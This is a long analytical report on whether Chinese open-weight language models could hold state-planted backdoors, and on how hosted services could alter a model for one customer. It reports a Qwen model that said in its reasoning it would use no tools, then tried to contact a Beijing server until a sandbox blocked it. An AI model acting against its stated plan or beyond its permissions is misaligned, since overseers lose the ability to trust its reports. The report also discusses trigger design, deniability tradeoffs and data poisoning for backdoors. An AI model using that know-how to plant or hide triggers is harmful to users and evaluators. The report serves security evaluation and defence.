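These results matter to anyone a K3 user might attack, but they don't show whether K3 could harm its own user. Anzen Research, which calls the government work "capability-side", later audited K3 for honesty, refusals, persuasion and resistance to jailbreaks. It found that the provider's filter, access to the model's reasoning and the wording of the scenario could each change a result several-fold. Tests through a hosted service may therefore give quite different results from tests of the downloaded weights.

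Automated tests of hosted models have the same limitation. AVID (2026), a database of AI vulnerabilities, lists a test of Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905 running on the servers of the American company Together AI. The model resisted 98 of 256 attempts to trick it into expressing hatred of humans. The attempts used known prompt-injection methods, so they were not a search for hidden behavior.

### Tests inside China

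The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, has also tested these models. In July 2025 it rated two models from DeepSeek, nine from Qwen and four from GLM, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). It rated one model "controllable" (the lowest risk class), three low risk, nine medium and two high. CAICT published most of its results without naming the models, so they are little help in choosing between them.

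CAICT and the Chinese company Ant Group also tested the full R1 model and found that 6 percent of its reasoning traces involved sensitive categories. In 2026, companies could register their models for a new round of tests and receive certificates. The tests that ChinAI highlights cover coding models, agents and smartphones, but don't include a search for backdoors. A search by CAICT would not reassure someone who fears a backdoor ordered by the Chinese state.

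ChinAI also describes a discovery at Peking University that the phrase "The distance between two paths in a tree" made R1 reason endlessly without answering, as a planted trigger might. Martin and colleagues mention a similar loop after a request for a program that decodes base64, a common way of encoding data. An attacker could use such phrases to waste a company's computing time. But random garbled characters could also make R1 reason endlessly, which suggests a general weakness in its reasoning rather than a planted trigger.

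### Comparing Qwen and DeepSeek models with American ones

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, February 2026) compared the activations of Llama and Qwen, because subtracting one model's weights from the other's would reveal nothing useful. Both researchers have ties to Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese developers, though they also looked for peculiarities in American models.

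They gave Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the same web pages and chats, about 100 million tokens in all, and recorded the activations in a middle layer of each model. They then trained a separate network, called a crosscoder, to rebuild these activations from 131,072 features, or recurring patterns. Their version divides the features into three groups. It rebuilds Qwen's activations from the Qwen-only and shared features, and Llama's from the Llama-only and shared features. Leaving out a small extra term, training minimises this sum:

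*error = ‖Qwen's activations − (Qwen-only + shared)‖² + ‖Llama's activations − (Llama-only + shared)‖²*

Patterns that help reconstruct both models' activations belong in the shared group, while those that help only with Qwen's tend to end up among the Qwen-only features, where an examiner can look for them. An ordinary crosscoder doesn't separate features this way, and its training favours shared ones, so it is more likely to miss patterns unique to one model.

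A program wrote a description of each feature, and the researchers picked out those that looked worrying. They tested these by steering, which means strengthening or weakening a feature while the model writes. Qwen3-8B normally refused a question about Tiananmen Square, but it answered with propaganda when the researchers strengthened one Qwen-only feature and more truthfully when they weakened it. The same pattern held across 30 prompts, while steering Llama in the equivalent direction had almost no effect. Using the crosscoder, the researchers also found narrower Qwen features for the status of Taiwan and Hong Kong, and a Llama feature that made the model assert American superiority.

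A second comparison, between OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, found a similar pro-CCP feature in the DeepSeek model. It is a small model that DeepSeek made by training a Qwen base model on R1's answers, not the full R1. The feature could have come from the Qwen base model or from DeepSeek's training, so this result isn't fully independent of the first.

Earlier research had led Jiralerspong and Bricken to look for the political features, so finding them was not very surprising. A feature in gpt-oss-20b that controls refusals on copyright grounds is better evidence that the method can find unadvertised behaviour, because the researchers didn't know about it beforehand. When they strengthened it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, citing copyright. So an examiner can find unexpected behaviour in a released model without having the model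 it was built from.

The method needs a lot of checking by hand, though, because most of the features it assigned to a single model did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. The results also depended partly on the random starting point of each training run. The broad pro-CCP feature appeared in all three runs, but the narrower ones appeared in only two. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the method for screening and following it with other tests. They make no claim about whether the developers trained these behaviours on purpose.

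A secret trigger would be much harder to find this way. The crosscoder learns only from the text it receives, and a rare trigger would probably not appear in 100 million tokens of web pages and chats. A backdoor might leave faint traces when the model processes ordinary text, as some did in the tests by Petrowitsch and colleagues, but Jiralerspong and Bricken did not try their method on a planted backdoor.

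The published examinations covered the following checkpoints:

| Examiner | Checkpoint | What they examined | Main result | Not tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martin and colleagues (HiddenLayer) | DeepSeek-R1 | Files and behaviour | No overtly malicious code; old jailbreaks worked | Triggers in the weights |
| Evans (HiddenLayer) | DeepSeek-R1 | Computational graph | Same architecture as V3 | Values of the weights |
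| Hugging Face | Every upload | Files | A scan result for each file | Behaviour and weights |
| Microsoft | DeepSeek-R1 | Not clear | Agreed to host the model | Not clear |
| *Detecting Hidden Backdoors in Large Language Models* | A few DeepSeek-R1 variants | Network traffic | No malicious intent seen; inconclusive | Weights |
| NIST (CAISI) | DeepSeek-R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | Behaviour | Easy to hijack and jailbreak | Triggers |
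| CAISI | Kimi K2 Thinking | Behaviour | Heavy censorship in Chinese | Triggers, hijacking |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Behaviour | About eight months behind the US frontier | Triggers, hijacking |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, 8-bit version | Behaviour | Resisted public hijacking attacks | Triggers |
| UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3, before the weights were public | Behaviour | Can attack weakly defended networks | Triggers, hijacking |
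| Anzen Research | Kimi K3 | Behaviour | Results vary several-fold with the set-up | Triggers |
| AVID | Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905, hosted by Together AI | Behaviour | Resisted 98 of 256 injection attempts | Files, weights, triggers |
| CAICT | 15 DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM models | Behaviour | Two rated high risk, mostly without names | No trigger search reported |
| Jiralerspong and Bricken | Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Internal activations | Features tied to CCP positions | Secret triggers, larger models |
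| CrowdStrike | DeepSeek-R1, R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Behaviour | Less secure code after some political phrases | Cause |
| Booz Allen | Qwen3-Coder, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro, MiniMax M2.5 | Behaviour | Mixed results for US government users | Cause |
| Hirundo | Qwen3-Coder, 30 billion parameters | Behaviour | More hackable code for a US contractor | Larger versions |

### What would a clean scan be worth?

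Suppose that someone did scan one of these checkpoints for triggers and found nothing. The value of that result depends mostly on how many backdoors the scanner misses:

*chance of a backdoor after a clean scan = (prior × miss rate) / (prior × miss rate + (1 − prior) × (1 − false-alarm rate))*

The prior is the chance of a backdoor before the scan. All the inputs here are hypothetical. Take a prior of 2 percent, a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, and two scanners, one that catches 90 percent of backdoors and one that catches 10 percent. Out of 10,000 models, 200 would then have a backdoor and 9,800 would not:

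| | Scanner that catches 90% | Scanner that catches 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models that pass | 20 | 180 |
| Clean models that pass | 9,310 | 9,310 |
| Chance of a backdoor after a clean scan | 0.2% | 1.9% |
| Chance of a backdoor after an alarm | 27% | 4% |

A clean result from the better scanner lowers the chance of a backdoor from 2 percent to about 0.2 percent. A clean result from the weaker one lowers it only to about 1.9 percent. Even with the better scanner, nearly three in four alarms would be false.

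Nobody knows which column is more accurate for an official release. Microsoft's scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that researchers had planted in much smaller models, but no one has measured how often any scanner finds one that a developer planted during pre-training in a model the size of R1. A file scan catches no backdoors in the weights, so a clean result would leave the chance of a backdoor at 2 percent.

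### Why a result covers only one hash

A test result applies only to the exact files that the examiner used. Tanveer's edits to Phi-2 showed that even a nearly identical file can behave differently when a trigger is present. The result therefore doesn't cover an adopter's copy with a different hash, though such a copy isn't necessarily dangerous.

The trading firm Jane Street set a puzzle in which contestants received all 671 billion weights of three backdoored copies of DeepSeek-V3 and had to find the backdoors. zxsimon, who took part with a friend, writes in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* that the organisers apparently used 20,000 GPU hours to train the copies. The pair began by trying many random prompts, which didn't quite work. A clean result from testing DeepSeek's own V3 would not have shown whether these copies had backdoors.

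Official releases with the same name can also differ. CAISI tested the 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 rather than the 16-bit one because Z.ai seems to serve the 8-bit version. The two versions have different weights and different hashes. CAISI compared its scores on two benchmarks with Z.ai's to check that compression hadn't made the model noticeably worse, but that comparison can't show that a rare behaviour is the same in both versions.

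An examiner also cannot assume that a model trained on another model's answers will inherit its behaviour. CrowdStrike found R1's political bias in the Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's output. But when the San Francisco company CTGT trained a model on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash, it found that the new model did not always inherit the censorship, according to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*. The DeepSeek model claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the new model said evidence showed that the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in such camps.

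A test result for one copy of a model applies to another copy if their hashes match, but only for the files the hashes cover. If an adopter uses the same weights with a different template or system prompt, the model may behave differently from the one tested.

### Has anyone confirmed a backdoor?

No backdoor seems to have been publicly confirmed in an official release from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu or MiniMax. In July 2026, Semafor reported that US officials feared backdoors in Chinese models, but that the fear "has never been established with any solid evidence". Help Net Security notes that Booz Allen's evidence of insecure code does not show a backdoor either.

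One apparent exception is the Center for Internet Security's *DeepSeek*, which mentions "what appears to be an intentionally hidden backdoor" in DeepSeek's code, with links to servers controlled by the Chinese government. The claim seems to concern code on the company's website, not the downloadable weights, since the passage is about the data that DeepSeek's own service collects from its users.

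On 20 November 2026, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) published a joint report on Chinese models. One of its findings is that their behaviour and security "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". This describes the problem fairly but is not a claim that anyone has found a backdoor. The report has a classified annex, so the committees may have evidence that outsiders can't examine.

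## How likely is it that a Chinese developer would plant a backdoor?

There is too little public evidence to estimate a probability. Jason Corso, a professor of AI at the University of Michigan, calls a deliberate backdoor "theoretically possible" and knows of no documented case, according to KrASIA's *Why open-weight AI is the new frontier in the US-China tech race*. The Chinese state could probably get a developer to plant a backdoor, but a spy agency would have trouble aiming it at particular targets and has easier ways into foreign computers. A backdoor in a popular official release therefore seems unlikely, though nobody can rule it out.

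Technical difficulty wouldn't protect users much, because a developer can add a trigger at the end of training and check that it works. Corso also argues that current models don't reliably retain conditional triggers. This is true of some triggers planted early in training, but Mada's worked every time in five models.

### What Chinese law requires

People concerned about backdoors usually cite the *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (National People's Congress, 2017) first. The law does not mention backdoors, but Article 7 obliges every organisation and citizen to "support, assist and cooperate with the state intelligence work in accordance with the law". Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask them for that help. Under Article 28, anyone who obstructs the agencies' lawful work risks a warning, prosecution or up to 15 days in detention.

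Legal scholars disagree about how much China's National Intelligence Law demands. Tanner (2017) argues in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* that the law turned an older duty to help prevent espionage into a duty to help the state collect intelligence. The law neither defines "intelligence work" nor gives anyone an explicit right to refuse. Jeremy Daum, who writes about Chinese law, doubts that the drafters meant Article 7 to require people to gather or share information. He points out that Article 11 describes intelligence as information about foreign-linked threats to China's security, and that the penalties apply only to obstruction. Even so, he thinks a direct request from the security services would be hard to resist.

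Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, paid the law firm Zhong Lun for a legal opinion, which concluded that no Chinese law lets the authorities demand a backdoor. *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?* (Yang, 2019) quotes a Beijing lawyer who called this argument "disingenuous" because it ignored the wider duty to cooperate. Another lawyer told Yang that Chinese companies had no way to fight such a demand in court. Huawei also promoted a review of the opinion by the London firm Clifford Chance, which carried a disclaimer that it was not a legal opinion on Chinese law, according to Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy*.

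The law's exact wording probably matters less than this debate suggests. Carlsson (2025) writes in *Kinas underrättelselag* that the law confirmed an existing practice, and that companies find it hard to refuse because of the party's power rather than any statute. The Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions* also describes the law as codifying existing practice. If they are right, a developer's promise never to cooperate offers little assurance, but the law is also weak evidence that the state wants backdoors in AI models.

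The state has other ways to influence developers. It can stop a company from releasing weights, as Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, and its content rules already affect how developers train their models. Developers' financial ties to the state vary. Zhipu has taken money from several cities' investment funds, and in January 2025 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to it, saying it was helping to modernise China's military. DeepSeek grew out of a private hedge fund. These ties don't show that anyone tampered with a model, and an intelligence agency could pressure a company with no state investors.

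### Which triggers would be useful to a state?

A backdoor in a widely used model could give a spy agency access to source code, passwords and customer records at thousands of organisations. But the agency can't choose who downloads the model, and it may not know which version a target runs or whether the model can use the network. A well-chosen trigger would solve only part of this problem:

| Trigger | How it would reach the target | Main weakness |
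|---|---|---|
| A secret phrase | A spy puts it in a document, web page or piece of code that the target's agent reads | The phrase may remain in the target's files, where investigators can find it |
| The name of an agency, company or product | It already occurs in the target's work | A tester might guess it, and it points to whoever wanted to harm that target |
| A date | It arrives everywhere at once | A tester can change the date, and the backdoor also affects users in China |

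A backdoor triggered by a secret phrase would suit espionage best because spies could choose their targets after the model's release. It would be most useful in an agent with network access, like the one in ProjectDiscovery's demonstration. However, an attacker who can get text to an agent may not need a backdoor, since CAISI found DeepSeek's 2025 models easy to hijack with hidden instructions. A backdoor would be a bigger advantage in newer models that resist such instructions, as GLM-5.2 did.

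The name of an American agency would suit as a trigger for a backdoor that makes the model write insecure code, though spies would still have to find the finished program and work out what was wrong with it. A date would suit as a trigger for sabotage during a crisis, when a state might want many systems to fail together and care less about being caught.

Chinese companies and public bodies run the same weights as foreign users, so a foreign spy agency that learned the trigger phrase could use the backdoor against them. The developer could train a separate version for use in China, but anyone who compared the two files would see that they differed.

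### How strong are the deterrents?

DeepSeek can't recall the V3 weights, so anyone who keeps the files can examine them years from now with better scanners, and the hash will show that they are the official ones. The risk of later discovery should worry a developer considering a backdoor, but less if the backdoor only has to work for a few months. Even if someone found one, the files wouldn't show whether the company, the state or one employee had planted it. An honest developer can't prove that its model is clean either, because, as Willison (2025) notes, access to the weights doesn't allow anyone to establish conclusively that a model won't add backdoors to the code it writes.

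Exposure of a backdoor would put at risk what China gains from open models. Webster's list of those gains includes goodwill abroad, customers for Chinese cloud companies, and attention that helps start-ups find investors and staff. After one confirmed backdoor, every Chinese developer could lose customers, including those that had nothing to do with it. The Cipher Brief's *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024) argues that the 2017 law had a similar effect, because other countries responded by scrutinising Chinese companies in general.

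A backdoor would also endanger influence that China can use openly. In the article that KrASIA republished, a lawyer at an international firm told Nikkei Asia that dependence on Chinese open models could become China's "new chokehold", like its control of rare earths. Homeland Security Newswire similarly argues that the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries agreed to found in Shanghai in July 2026, could also ration the Chinese models it spreads. This influence is weaker than control of rare earths, because existing downloads would keep working if China stopped releasing new models.

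These commercial costs would matter a great deal to Alibaba, but perhaps not to an intelligence agency, which would get the information while exporters lost the sales. The United States has accepted that trade-off before. Documents published in 2014 showed that its National Security Agency (NSA) had intercepted American-made network equipment on its way to foreign customers and installed surveillance tools. The chief executive of Cisco, whose equipment appeared in published photographs, complained to President Obama that such operations damaged trust in American technology.

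A stronger reason to doubt that a developer would plant a backdoor is that other methods are available. The Chinese hackers known as Salt Typhoon broke into several large American telecoms companies without needing a Chinese AI model. In August 2025, American and allied agencies reported that the group had been having considerable success exploiting flaws that were already public.

China also has a regular supply of newly discovered software flaws. Since September 2021, companies there have had to report flaws in their own products to the industry ministry within 48 hours. Colville, in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, reports that Z.ai took down a public list of flaws GLM-5.3 had found from its website and said that future findings would go through state databases. An ordinary flaw can be exploited whichever AI model the victim uses, and its discovery doesn't incriminate a Chinese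 developer. But it can't be exploited once the victim installs a fix, and it is little use against a well-maintained network that trusts a Chinese model inside it. A state might therefore want a backdoor in addition to its other methods.

### Could a backdoor pass for a mistake?

A flaw in a single program can easily look like an accident, but an examiner can repeat a request to a model as often as necessary and check whether the flaw depends on the context.

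A developer planting a backdoor has to choose between making it reliable and making it deniable, because a larger effect is easier to detect. Suppose a model normally puts a certain flaw in 20 percent of its programs. If a trigger raises this to 90 percent, comparing about ten programs written with the trigger and ten without will usually reveal the difference. If the trigger raises it only to 25 percent, an examiner needs about 1,100 of each for an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result. The examiner can make this comparison only after guessing the trigger, and even a large difference doesn't show intent, as the tests of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Coder illustrate.

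A recent dispute over another Qwen model also concerned intent. In October 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere, a potential rival of Alibaba, asked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting malware downloads. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no external tools, but then tried to send a short piece of placeholder text to a server in Beijing, according to The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server*. Cohere's sandbox blocked the attempt. When the researchers then gave the model the start of a network command to complete, some of the addresses it filled in belonged to Alibaba's servers in China.

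Outside researchers suggested a harmless cause. Alibaba probably trained the model on thousands of practice tasks, and if those tasks stored files on Alibaba's cloud, the model would have learned to send files there. The researchers added that supplying half a command steers the model towards an upload and doesn't measure how often the model attempts one unprompted. Cohere's co-founder Ivan Zhang himself said it was "really hard to assign intention or motivation".

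The harmless explanation seems more likely. A spy would want real data, not placeholder text, and would probably not choose a server whose address points to Beijing. Cohere could test this further by running the original task thousands of times, with worthless files in some runs and realistic secrets in others. If the model mainly uploaded the secrets, a training habit would be a much less convincing explanation. But even an accidental habit could leak a company's data if nothing blocked the connection.

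### Who could act without the company's knowledge?

A single employee might be able to plant a backdoor. Paxton-Fear needed only ten poisoned examples, according to Digital Trends, and that many would be easy to hide in a large fine-tuning set. Unlike Paxton-Fear, an employee at a developer would have to contend with colleagues who might filter the data and later training that might weaken the backdoor. The employee could be working for a criminal group or a foreign government.

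The Chinese state would not have to involve the company's management either. Articles 7 and 14 apply to citizens as well as organisations, and Tanner warns that officials could approach staff individually. Article 7 also requires people to keep intelligence work secret, so an engineer who received such a request might not be allowed to tell the company. Its executives could then truthfully say they knew of no backdoor.

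Poisoning web pages takes even less access, though a useful attack would probably need more than the 250 documents that were enough to make models output gibberish. Anyone could try it, including people who don't care about damaging Chinese exports. A rival government might even want that damage.

### What the xz, Huawei and Kaspersky cases proved

The xz case is the clearest example of someone secretly planting a backdoor in open-source software. xz Utils is a set of compression tools that most versions of Linux include. From 2021, a contributor using the name Jia Tan did useful work on it and gradually gained the right to publish new versions. In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor that let the holder of a secret cryptographic key run commands on affected servers. Most of the malicious code was hidden in files that looked like test data. Another change added a stray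 full stop to a build file, which looked like a typing error but disabled a security feature.

Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to xz and published his findings on 29 March, about five weeks after the release. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

The xz case shows that someone was willing to spend years on such an attack and to publish the result where anyone could study it. Its discovery is less reassuring about detecting backdoors in models, because the delay that exposed it would probably not occur in a model. A backdoored network normally does the same calculations as a clean one, only with different numbers. The xz backdoor did have one advantage over a trigger phrase, because someone who observed an attack could not have repeated it without the secret key, whereas anyone who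 finds a trigger phrase in a log can use it.

Investigators found security flaws in Huawei's products but did not publicly prove that the company had planted a backdoor. A US congressional investigation concluded in 2012 that the Chinese state could misuse the equipment, but not that it had. British experts examined Huawei's source code for years and reported serious defects in 2019, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre did not believe Chinese state interference had caused them.

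The most serious public allegation came from Bloomberg in 2021. It reported that Australian intelligence had traced a 2012 breach of a telecoms network to a malicious software update from Huawei, and suspected that Chinese spies had infiltrated the company's technicians. Bloomberg found no evidence that Huawei's senior managers were involved, and Huawei rejected the allegation. If the allegation is true, the Chinese state acted through Huawei's staff, possibly without the company's knowledge.

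Kaspersky is a Russian company whose antivirus software can read nearly every file on a computer. In 2017, American newspapers reported that Russian hackers had used the software to find secret NSA files on a worker's home computer. Kaspersky admitted that its software had copied such files, but said it had done so because it flagged them as malware, and that the company had deleted them without sharing them. Public evidence has not settled whether the company knowingly helped Russian intelligence. The software's normal access would have been enough for the theft, and an AI agent with broad permissions poses a similar danger.

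The Huawei and Kaspersky cases are therefore evidence that a foreign supplier can be in a position to do harm, but not that suppliers usually do it. They are also imperfect comparisons because both companies could update products already in use, whereas a downloaded checkpoint doesn't change unless its user replaces it.

### Does the same reasoning apply to American models?

The known example of a company selling rigged products for a state is Western. From 1970, the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines. They sold weakened machines to more than 100 countries and read those countries' messages for decades. The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF published the full story in 2020.

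American open-weight models raise the same technical problem as Chinese ones, as Mada's test on gpt-oss-120b showed. With a closed model, outsiders can't examine the weights or record a hash of them, and the company could give one customer a different version without the customer noticing. Eugene Lee, an AI engineer in Hong Kong, told Nikkei Asia that outsiders can't see whether a closed model has a backdoor, according to the article on KrASIA.

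The law differs, at least on paper. Tanner notes that American companies have sued over the security services' demands for information. Microsoft won an appeal against an order to hand over data stored in Dublin, though Yang adds that the United States then passed a law requiring companies to provide data held abroad. The courts make secret coercion harder, but they would not have stopped Crypto AG's owners, who did not need to coerce their own company.

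How much the developer's country matters also depends on who adopts the model. An American defence contractor has good reason to fear the Chinese government more than its own, while a government in India or Brazil might reasonably worry about both the Chinese and American governments.

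## Are downloaded weights safer than the developer's hosted service?

Downloaded weights are safer for confidential data, because prompts can stay on the user's own machines. The developer also can't change the downloaded copy later. But a backdoor already in the weights is still there after download, and the user has to load files that a customer of the hosted service doesn't.

Many adopters choose a third arrangement and pay a cloud company outside China to run the published weights. The three differ in who has to be trusted:

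| | Chinese developer's app or API | Same weights on a non-Chinese cloud | User's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the prompts? | The developer and its service providers | The cloud company | Nobody else, unless an agent or other software sends them out |
| Who can change the model unnoticed? | The developer | The cloud company | Someone with access to the machines, though a hash check would reveal changed weights |
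| Who can single out one customer? | The developer | The cloud company; the developer would need a trigger in the customer's prompts | The developer, but only with a trigger in the user's prompts |
| What can the user inspect? | The answers | The answers, and the published weights if the host really uses them | The weights, activations, template, code and network traffic |

A product's brand doesn't show whether it uses downloaded weights or the developer's hosted service. Fedasiuk notes that several American developers build DeepSeek or Qwen into their applications by sending requests to the model developer's servers in China. Customers therefore have to ask who runs the servers.

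### What DeepSeek collects

DeepSeek (2026) states in its privacy policy, last updated on 10 February, that it collects, processes and stores personal data directly in China. It keeps what users type for at least as long as they have an account, and uses it to train and improve its models. It may also share the data with law enforcement agencies and other public authorities if it believes in good faith that this is necessary. American AI companies reserve similar rights. The main difference is which government can demand the data and whether the company could refuse.

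The model doesn't retain earlier requests, so an application usually resends the previous conversation with each API request, along with any documents or code the model needs. A start-up that builds a coding assistant on the API therefore sends DeepSeek pieces of its own source code throughout the day. Fedasiuk puts the limit for DeepSeek V3 at about 100,000 words per request.

DeepSeek's privacy policy doesn't cover people who use another company's product built on DeepSeek's API. That company has to tell its customers what happens to their data, and they may never learn that DeepSeek receives it.

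Fortune (2025) reported that researchers also found code in DeepSeek's login process that linked it to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company. Neither company answered requests for comment. The code is a reason for concern about the hosted service but not the downloadable weights, and it doesn't prove that user data reached China Mobile.

### The database that Wiz found open

In January 2025 the cloud-security company Wiz examined DeepSeek's public web addresses and within minutes found a database that anyone could open without a password. Wiz listed about 30 addresses, most of them harmless, then checked for services on less common network ports. Two of these ports led to the database, which had a page where visitors could run commands from a browser.

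One table held more than a million log entries, dating from 6 January. They included users' chats in plain text, secret keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. The number of entries is not a count of conversations, and Wiz doesn't say how many users the logs covered. Wiz reports that an outsider would have had full control of the database and, depending on its settings, might also have been able to copy passwords and files from the server. To avoid intruding further, the team only listed the contents and did not test this.

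DeepSeek closed the database promptly after Wiz reported it. According to CPO Magazine, Wiz said there was no other clear sign of abuse. The magazine pointed out that someone else may have found the database first, since an ordinary scan could find it.

This was a basic mistake that a company in any country could make. It shows that users of a hosted service depend on the operator's competence as well as its intentions. The finding is nearly two years old, so it is poor evidence of how well DeepSeek protects its servers now.

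### What regulators found and what has changed

In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner said that DeepSeek was transferring personal data to China without adequate safeguards. The EU lets data move freely to countries whose data protection it has formally judged adequate, and China is not one of them.

In *DeepSeek and the China data question*, the law professor Christakis questions the legal basis of this finding. The EU's transfer rules apply when one organisation sends data to another outside the EU. With DeepSeek, the user's phone or computer sends the data straight to the Chinese company. Guidance from the EU's data protection board gives a nearly identical situation as an example where the transfer rules do not apply. DeepSeek would still need a lawful reason to collect the data and would have to keep it secure.

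The distinction makes little practical difference to users, whose data ends up in China either way, but it could decide a court case for a regulator. The law on transfers to China is also unsettled for other companies. In June 2026, Ireland's regulator was reconsidering its ban on TikTok's transfers after a court ruling, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (2026).

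DeepSeek has changed some of its practices under pressure. In South Korea, it admitted failures and suspended the service. It then let users opt out of having their data used for training, blocked data transfers to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, and resumed the service within ten weeks. In Europe, it first claimed that EU law did not apply to it. It appointed a legal representative only in late May 2025, nearly four months after Italy banned the service. European users can now also opt out of training.

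Christakis also writes that DeepSeek's December 2024 policy did not state where the company stored data, and that an update on 14 February 2025 added this. That seems to be wrong, or true of only one version, because Fortune had already reported on 5 February that the policy named servers in China. An undated older policy on DeepSeek's website also names them.

DeepSeek still stores the data in China, which is the most important fact for a foreign company. Opting out of training doesn't stop DeepSeek from collecting data, and Christakis doubts that European regulators can check whether it honours opt-out requests.

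### How a host could change the model for one customer

The operator of a hosted service can replace the weights behind a model's name, add instructions to the prompt or filter the answers. Operators routinely do this for ordinary reasons, such as fixing a fault. Customers don't receive the weight files, so they can't compare hashes to check whether the weights have changed.

Anthropic has accused seven Chinese labs of substituting Claude for their own models by relaying customers' requests to it in order to collect its answers (Stan, 2026, *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*). Anthropic counted about 190 million exchanges, including more than 151 million by Alibaba, about 23 million by Moonshot and more than 12.1 million by DeepSeek. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse of Claude that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August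 2026.

In one ten-day period, Moonshot allegedly sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than six requests per account per day, about what an ordinary user might send. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026), Anthropic says the labs presented Claude's answers as their own and exposed sensitive military and government data.

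If this is true, some people who thought they were using Kimi received answers from Claude, and their prompts went to an American company. Anyone testing Kimi through Moonshot's service might also have been testing Claude. Someone running the downloaded weights would not have been affected. The figures come from Anthropic, which competes with these labs. The Information reported in September that China's internet regulator was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot over user data that may have reached Anthropic. Stan had not verified that report, and an investigation would not prove the accusation.

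An operator can also treat one customer differently from the rest. It knows which account sent each request, and DeepSeek's policy lists IP addresses and device identifiers among the data it collects. A developer under orders to attack one company could send only that company's requests to a modified model. If the company's agent executes commands it receives from the API, the developer could attack without a backdoored model by putting a malicious command in an answer.

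None of the evidence here shows that a Chinese developer has selectively altered answers from its hosted service, but this would be hard to catch. If a host altered the answers to one request in 1,000 at random, a customer who sent 100 test prompts would have less than a 10 percent chance of receiving even one altered answer. If the host altered only one customer's answers, testing by others would not reveal it.

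With downloaded weights, the developer has to decide how a backdoor will behave before releasing them. The backdoor must identify its target from the text of the prompt, and anyone else who downloads the checkpoint can examine it.

### DeepSeek-R1 on two companies' servers

A model offered under the same name by two hosts can give different answers on each. In June 2026, *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (Arbabi and Kerschbaum) compared DeepSeek-R1 on DeepSeek's own service with DeepSeek-R1 on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running other companies' models. The study put 100 questions on sensitive Chinese topics to these two systems and six others, mostly Western. It also asked 100 questions about contested issues in American politics.

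To compare the answers, they used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers. Texts with similar content get lists that point in similar directions. The cosine distance between two lists is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. The score for each system is:

*deviation = average distance between its answer and the other seven systems' answers, averaged over all questions*

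A high score means that a system answers unlike the others. It doesn't show which of them is right, and the size of the number means little except in comparison:

| System | Chinese topics | Other systems' average | American topics | Other systems' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 on DeepSeek's service | 0.0561 | 0.0227 | 0.0296 | 0.0278 |
| DeepSeek-R1 on Amazon Bedrock | 0.0286 | 0.0318 | 0.0274 | 0.0285 |

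Measured by embedding score, DeepSeek's own service differed greatly from the other systems on Chinese topics, but the version on Bedrock did not. On American topics, neither differed significantly. The score can be misleading, since it also flagged Claude on the American questions, apparently because of Claude's style. Arbabi and Kerschbaum therefore had two language models rate the answers for evasion, refusal and slanted framing. On a ten-point scale, the judges scored DeepSeek's service a median of 6 and 7 points above the other systems, and the Bedrock version level with them or half a point below.

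The study doesn't explain the gap. DeepSeek may have used a filter or a different system prompt, and Amazon may have added something of its own. The two companies may also have run different checkpoints. Arbabi and Kerschbaum did not run the downloaded weights themselves. Doing so would have helped separate these causes.

The result also doesn't rule out political bias in the published weights. CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines and found that they repeated party narratives more often than American models did. Both findings can be true because CAISI found such narratives in only 5 percent of DeepSeek V3.1's English answers, and a few slanted answers in 100 would barely change an average and wouldn't change a median at all.

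American companies' services can differ from their published weights too. On 50 questions about Meta, the company's own chatbot answered differently from the other systems, while the published Llama 4 model it is based on did not.

A security team that tests DeepSeek's API and then installs the weights has tested a different system from the one it will use. The same problem arises when a company reads a report on the weights and then buys access from a host.

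### What Kimi K3's licence asks of hosting companies

A cloud company outside China can normally run open weights without any contact with the developer. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, a standard licence with very few conditions. But Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosting companies to reach an agreement with it first.

A "Model as a Service" business must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million in any 12 months, including revenue unrelated to K3. The term covers any business that lets outsiders run or fine-tune a language model with meaningful control over the inputs, settings or training data. Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud that resells models already exceeds it.

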